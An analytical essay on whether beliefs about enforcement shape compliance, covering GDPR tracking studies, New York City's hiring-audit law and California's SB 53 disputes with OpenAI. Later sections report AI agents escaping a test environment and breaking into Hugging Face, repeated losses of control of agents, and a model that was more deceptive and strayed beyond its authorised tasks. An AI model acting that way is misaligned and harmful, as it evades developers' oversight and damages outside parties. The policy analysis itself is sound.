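Trackers are part of what a company does with data, as opposed to what its privacy policy says it does. A tracker is a piece of code from another company that records what visitors do on a website, often to choose advertisements for them. *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on online tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2026) compares websites that had to follow the law with websites that didn't, from a year before it took effect until 20 months after. *Did EU Data Laws Really Rein in Online Tracking?* (Miller, 2025), a summary of the research, gives the sample as 29,735 websites. The main comparison covers the 294 publishers with data for all 32 months.

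The method, called difference-in-differences, uses the other websites to estimate what would have happened without the law. For example, if EU publishers went from 20 trackers to 23 while the others went from 20 to 27, the estimated effect would be a reduction of four trackers, even though tracking rose in both groups. The actual study also found a reduction of about four trackers per publisher, or 15%, despite an overall rise. Trackers that collect and share personally identifying information accounted for 2.2 of the four. The reduction in advertising trackers was slight.

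The gap between the groups may understate the GDPR's effect, because publishers in the comparison group may also have reduced their connections to outside technology companies. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) cites research in which websites for audiences outside the EU did so after the GDPR.

The size of the reduction doesn't show how much publishers feared enforcement, because the GDPR brought stricter duties and much higher maximum fines at the same time. A publisher that removed four trackers may have feared a fine, learned from a lawyer that it needed consent, or taken the chance to delete unused code. Some publishers also can't fully control their trackers. Miller notes that advertisers may put cookies in adverts without the publisher knowing, so even a publisher that is sure it would be fined could still have them.

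One event during the study comes closer to isolating the effect of enforcement. In 2019 Google was fined €50 million under the GDPR, while the law itself stayed the same. Miller reports that the number of trackers fell afterwards but later rebounded. This fits the experiential effect, which predicts that the news would worry publishers until they saw that no authority was pursuing them. But Google's own changes to its products could have altered the count on thousands of websites without any publisher making a decision. Miller also gives no figures for the fall or the rebound, so they are hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

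The rebound contrasts with the German website owners, almost all of whom kept their anonymisation on. Publishers earn money from tracking, so they have a reason to add trackers again whenever the risk of enforcement seems to fade, while a website owner gains almost nothing by turning anonymisation off. One reminder can be enough when the fix is easy and permanent, but an authority that wants companies to keep giving up income probably has to remain visible.

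### The same websites from ten countries

Yu and colleagues visited the same 525 globally popular websites through servers in each of ten countries. On average, the websites made 50.5% fewer connections to trackers when the visit came from an EU country. Comparing each website with itself rules out many other explanations, such as differences between companies in their engineers or workplace culture.

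The difference depends partly on what the visitor does. In a sample of 36 of these websites, not responding to the cookie banner reduced tracking in Germany by 48.5%. Miller writes that most people click "accept all", so the 50.5% probably overstates the protection ordinary Germans get. The study also counts connections rather than violations, and a connection can be legal.

Separating the effect of a law from the effect of its enforcement requires comparing countries with the same kind of law but different levels of enforcement. Yu and colleagues classify ten countries by type of law and level of enforcement. In opt-in countries, a website needs consent before it tracks a visitor, while in opt-out countries it may track visitors until they object.

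| Enforcement | Opt-in | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| High | Germany, Spain | None |
| Medium | South Korea | Australia, Canada, United States (California) |
| Low | Brazil, India, Singapore, South Africa | None |

The 50.5% figure compares the top row with all the rows below it, so it mixes the effect of enforcement with the effect of the type of law. All the opt-out countries have medium enforcement, so the data cannot show what stronger enforcement would do under an opt-out law.

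The comparison counts against the idea that enforcement is all that matters. Australia and the United States had the most tracking, although both enforce their laws more actively than Brazil, India, Singapore and South Africa. Opt-in countries generally had less tracking. A company that considered only the risk of a penalty would have more reason to limit tracking in California than in India. Companies may follow an opt-in rule because it is the rule, or apply one setting to every country that requires consent. Advertisers may also pay more to reach Americans and Australians, which would give companies a reason to track them more.

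The opt-in column would give the best estimate of the effect of enforcement, because it compares Germany and Spain at the top with four countries with little enforcement at the bottom. But the laws in these countries differ in more than their enforcement, and the enforcement ratings are rough. The ratings rest partly on 833 fines, totalling about €3 billion, that authorities across the EU imposed for using data without a proper legal basis, and many of these fines may have nothing to do with tracking. Comparing EU countries would be better, because they share the GDPR but differ greatly in how often a case ends in a fine.

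### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants to have the tool independently audited for racial and gender bias and to publish a summary of the results. A first violation carries a penalty of up to $500, and each later one up to $1,500. Outsiders often can't tell whether an employer has these duties, whereas anyone with the right software can see a website's trackers.

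In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits. They found that 18 employers (4.6%) had posted audits and 13 had posted the notices for applicants that the law requires.

The 18 audits among 391 employers would mean 4.6% compliance only if the law covered all of those employers. It covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, which under the city's rules means roughly that the tool's score is the only criterion, outweighs every other criterion or can overrule a human decision. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several may not need an audit. Employers largely decide for themselves whether they are covered, and they don't have to tell anyone what they decided. If only 20 of the 391 were covered, 18 audits would mean 90%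 compliance, and if 300 were covered, 6%. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because a missing audit doesn't show that an employer broke the law.

Employers also have a reason to decide that they aren't covered. A published audit that shows bias could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, which may cost far more than $1,500. Nearly all the audits the students found reported results above a common rule of thumb for fair hiring. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have stopped using the tool, changed how much weight recruiters give it, or not published the audit. If they didn't publish, fear of discrimination law would be reducing compliance with the audit law.

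In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Few complaints were to be expected, since rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, three quarters of the calls about these tools didn't reach the right place. The department had also looked at 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

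Employers therefore had good reason to doubt that anyone would enforce this law, but nobody has shown that such doubts explain the missing audits. Neither investigation asked employers what they expected the city to do. The question would be easier to answer if the city required every large employer to publish either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. An employer that published neither would clearly be in breach, and inspectors could check a random sample of the statements. Researchers could ask employers beforehand how likely they thought such a check was.

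## AI companies and their safety policies

New York's employers decide for themselves whether the audit law covers them. The largest AI companies have even more freedom, because they write the safety rules they promise to follow. Since January 2026, a California law has required them to keep those promises.

A published safety policy is mostly a list of "if, then" commitments. The company picks a dangerous ability, such as carrying out cyberattacks without human help, and explains how it will test new models for it and what it will do if a model reaches a certain level, for example monitor the model constantly or hold back its release. To keep these commitments, staff must run the test, judge the result honestly, build the safeguard and delay the launch until the safeguard works. Outsiders see little of this beyond what the company chooses to publish.

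An adherence record is documented evidence of whether a company followed its own published policy. It doesn't show what anyone at the company believed about enforcement, and there is very little evidence of those beliefs.

### Promises that no regulator enforced

In 2023, AI companies began making voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues turned eight commitments into detailed criteria and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. For protecting weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

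Some of the zeros may reflect secrecy rather than neglect, since describing security in detail also helps thieves. The spread of the overall scores is still informative, because the companies all had similar grounds to doubt enforcement. No law required any of them to keep these promises, yet some could show far more evidence of compliance than others. Money, customers' demands or a wish to look responsible probably explain more of the difference than fear of a regulator.

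The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes broader ratings twice a year in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. By July 2026 the index covered nine companies. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines.

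The index grades companies on safety, while the White House scores measure how well they keep their promises. A company that promises almost nothing can keep every promise and still deserve a poor safety grade, and it can be less safe than a company that makes ambitious promises and breaks a few.

### What SB 53 requires

The strictest requirements in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must explain how the company sets danger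 thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and handles risks from models that only its own staff use. Each company decides its own thresholds and safeguards, but must then comply with the framework it has written.

Only the state's attorney general can sue over a breach. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Amendments had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis.

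SB 53's low maximum penalty limits how much beliefs about enforcement can affect compliance. Suppose that postponing a model by a month would cost a company $50 million in lost sales. If the company had no other reason to comply, it would release the model even if it were certain of a $1 million penalty, or even the original $10 million. Doubts about whether California will enforce the law should therefore have little effect on such expensive decisions, unless the company expects dozens of violations or a scandal. They could matter more for duties that cost little, such as publishing a risk rating that staff have already worked out.

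Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about new models and reporting serious incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. A researcher could compare companies just below and just above $500 million in revenue to see whether the threat of a penalty affects compliance, though there may be too few such companies to give a clear answer.

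Under SB 53, detection also depends partly on practitioners. Employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report a violation to the attorney general, and the company must not punish them for it. If 20 such employees know about a breach and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If they come to think that the attorney general ignores such reports, and each one's chance drops to 1%, the overall chance drops to about 18%. Their doubt that violations are punished would then make detection less likely too. According to the Assembly's analysis, amendments removed contractors from this protection, so fewer people can safely report.

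A company that doubts it can keep a promise can also legally change the promise. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. A company could therefore have a perfect adherence record while weakening its safeguards every year.

### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating required extra safeguards and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. The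 safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

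Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to decide whether the model is autonomous. The company said it had no definitive test for this and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. It went by that evidence and released the model, though it could have assumed the danger was present and added the safeguards. Doubt about whether a condition can be measured can therefore lead to fewer safeguards without anyone deciding to break a rule.

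The second accusation, in September, was about unpublished risk tiers. In May, OpenAI had published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in which it said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026.

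OpenAI again said it was confident it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover loss of control, so the older assessments can't replace the missing tiers for that danger.

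A court would have to decide which promises in the two documents are binding and how to count the breaches. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if each release were one violation, or $12 million if each of the four missing tiers counted separately for each release.

The effort required doesn't easily explain the missing tiers. OpenAI had already tested the models for cyberattack ability, so publishing a tier for that danger would presumably have taken little extra work. The staff involved may have thought that the older framework was enough or that nobody would check. They may also have been unable to agree on a tier for loss of control, or unwilling to publish it. Only the belief that nobody would check is about enforceability, and no one outside the company can tell which explanation is right without asking the people who prepared the reports.

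### The July incident and the reporting rule

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had switched off its usual safety filters to measure the agents' hacking ability, but hadn't told them to attack another company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI investigated and found evidence that its training may have accidentally rewarded some of the behaviour behind the incident.

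SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. But an official from that office said at an August hearing that this incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They think the last condition is the hardest to meet. KQED, however, reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's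 reading fits the text better, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not deception.

OpenAI therefore published an account of an incident that it arguably had no duty to report. Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days earlier, so OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent, and its account is weak evidence of safety practice going beyond the law.

Researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research then investigated with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how it had responded. Their report describes in detail what the agents did, but can't show whether OpenAI followed its own policy.

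Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Compliance with New York's audit rule is similarly unclear. California receives no reports below the threshold, and the absence of a report could mean that nothing happened, that the law didn't cover what happened, or that a company broke the law.

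### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and that it recently admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

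OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI* (Barmann, 2026), he added that OpenAI takes the problem seriously and has worked constructively with the attorney general's office. That last claim contradicts the complaint, in which the attorney general accuses OpenAI of withholding information. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes the alleged obstruction as central to the case.

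The lawsuit doesn't appear to rely on SB 53. The laws named on the front of the complaint are California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers activities that harm or endanger the public. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, summarizes the claims and lists no violation of SB 53 either. The alleged breach of internal policies instead supports the argument that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading.

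These older laws may be more useful to the attorney general. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Under the other two laws, the attorney general is asking the court to stop the unsafe practices, make the defendants surrender profits gained through unfair competition, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000 per defendant. A court order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could cost it far more.

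An OpenAI engineer who said in January that California would never enforce SB 53 might still turn out to be right, even though California has sued the company over its safety practices. Researchers measuring beliefs about enforceability should therefore ask both whether the specific rule will be enforced and how likely a breach is to lead to serious legal trouble of any kind.

### Pauses that no regulator ordered

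While these accusations accumulated, OpenAI also paused some internal work on its upcoming Astra model until it had stronger security controls. It had found in August that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), OpenAI said its new safeguards for testing and training had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

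On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful actions). It paused work again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

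No regulator ordered the company's restraint, but fear of enforcement may still have influenced it. The table shows that restraint alongside what authorities were doing at the time.

| 2026 | Action by authorities | Action by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| August | Alabama subpoenas OpenAI, and other states ask it for information | Pauses some work on Astra and some reinforcement learning |
| September | California says it is investigating | Stops its most advanced training and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |
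| October | Eight states sue OpenAI | Resumes training |
| November | California sues OpenAI | Releases a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra |

The dates fit deterrence but also fit other explanations. Managers may have been alarmed by what their models had done. They may have worried that another break-in would ruin the company's reputation, or that customers wouldn't buy an agent that exceeds its instructions. One incident can prompt both an investigation and a pause, so the two will occur close together even if neither causes the other.

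SB 53's penalties can hardly explain the pauses, because they are tiny compared with the cost of stopping advanced training for 11 days. Fear of lawsuits is a more plausible reason. An internal record of what managers discussed before each pause would help test this, particularly if it included how likely they thought a lawsuit was and what they would have done without that risk.

Counting pauses is also a poor way to compare companies. OpenAI stopped work in September because a model had gained internet access it shouldn't have had. Another company might never stop because its containment is better, or because its monitoring is worse and it misses such problems.

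In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford them, but might still be necessary. The request also fits the reassurance that Thornton and colleagues described among US firms, because a company already paying for monitoring has good reason to want the same rule enforced on its competitors.

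### How other companies changed their promises

Anthropic supported SB 53 while OpenAI opposed it, but both have loosened their own policies. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic dropped this firm commitment in the policy's third version, in February 2026. It argued that one company couldn't meet some of the strictest requirements alone, and that stopping while less careful competitors carried on could make the world less safe. It promised instead to publish regular reports on its models' risks.

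This is one of the few cases in which a company publicly doubted that a safety rule could be met and then acted on the doubt. Anthropic changed the rule rather than breaking it, so a later check of its compliance would find no breach. Its explanation may be sincere, but a company that wanted to keep up with its competitors would have a motive to give the same one.

OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. Its revised Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In both cases, how strict a company is depends partly on what it expects its competitors to do.

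In April 2026, without an order from a regulator, Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. It released a model of the same class to the public only in June, with extra safeguards. Within six months, the company had weakened a general promise to hold back and then held back a particular model, so either decision alone would give a misleading picture of its safety practice.

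Whether a company has kept a safety commitment can depend on what counts as a release. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public as an "experimental" model, but it didn't publish the model's safety document until weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, but Google denied having broken it. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its report before or at the same time as it makes a new frontier model available. That leaves less room for such arguments, although the developer still decides how the tests in the report are designed.

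In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which explains how companies can meet their legal duties. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. A refusal like this may come from doubt that the code can be followed or from unwillingness to follow it. Because the code is voluntary, refusing to sign it doesn't break the law.

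The companies also differ in what they disclose. When KQED reported on the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed that a model had escaped containment. According to Mission Local, Meta and Anthropic later disclosed incidents in which their systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations. KQED points out that other companies may have had incidents they didn't disclose. A count of known incidents could therefore rank a company that reports its failures as less safe than one that hides them.

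### What staff could see of enforcement

Staff at these companies had far more evidence of enforcement at the end of 2026 than at the start. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August, a date left unchanged by the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties. The Commission can demand information and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, several hundred times California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. The Commission sent its first requests for information on 24 August.

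The Commission's unit for evaluating models has 36 people, which is small compared with the safety staff of the companies it oversees. But those companies are few, and if the unit concentrated on 12 developers, it would have three people for each. No data protection authority could assign three people to every firm that handles personal data, so practitioners who know how rarely the GDPR leads to a fine may underestimate the risk of one for AI developers.

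The rules for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could punish anyone for breaking them. Researchers could use that year to study enforceability by checking whether companies' safety documents became more complete after August 2026. They would also need to check the preceding months, because a company that expected enforcement in August might have started preparing in spring.

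CBS News reported in October that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

An employee could conclude from this that regulators have begun to check AI companies' safety work, or that they respond to incidents that reach the news but would never discover a skipped test or a missing risk rating. An employee who drew the second conclusion might put the chance of an investigation at 90% after a public break-in and at 1% after an unpublicized breach of the policy. A survey that asked only whether regulators are "active" would not capture this difference.

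Many employees may also know little about the enforcement that does occur. Lawyers usually answer subpoenas, and SB 53 keeps incident reports and employees' reports to the attorney general out of public records. The state will publish its first anonymous summaries of both in 2027. Until then, a safety researcher can learn only from rumours and the news whether colleagues elsewhere have reported anything and whether it led to action.

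### What staff say

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI explained its part in the Hugging Face incident, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the means to control the pace, which is a narrower request than the call for a slowdown that Mission Local describes.

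The letter suggests that the signatories don't expect companies to control the pace by themselves. They may also think the tools for checking an international agreement aren't ready, which would be a doubt about enforceability. But the letter doesn't include their estimate of how likely a company is to be caught breaking its current safety policy. The signatories may also be more worried than their colleagues, since they chose to sign. And an employee who signs may be doing excellent safety work, so the letter isn't evidence that doubters comply less.

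Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that models cheating their way through a company's infrastructure were "a really difficult problem to defend against" and one reason for leaving to start a security company. That is close to an achievability belief. If people with strong doubts tend to leave, a survey of current staff will miss them, much as interviews with developers who have done GDPR work miss those who ignored the law. The company may also become less safe by losing the people who understood the problem best.

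The attorney general's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress could soon lead to a catastrophic loss of control. This too is a belief about danger, and someone who holds it might work harder on safeguards whatever they think of regulators.

No known survey has asked staff at the leading AI companies how likely a breach of a safety policy is to be detected and punished, then compared their answers with what their companies did. The closest is Lai and colleagues' small survey, which asked about worries over legal risk but didn't check anybody's practice. The evidence on the leading companies consists of records of their behaviour and a few public statements.

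Researchers would do better to compare commitments within each company than to compare companies, because there are so few of them. With six companies, even a correlation of 0.8 between staff's average belief that the rules can be enforced and the companies' ranking for adherence wouldn't be statistically significant. Researchers could list 20 commitments from a company's policy, such as publishing a risk tier or having outsiders test a model. For each one, they could ask staff how likely it is that someone would notice a breach and that it would have consequences, and whether the team has the time and tools to keep the commitment. Auditors with access to internal records would then check which commitments the company kept for its next release. If it kept the ones that staff thought others could check and neglected the rest, that would suggest deterrence. If it neglected mainly the ones that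 staff thought they couldn't meet, better tests and more time would probably help more than stronger enforcement.
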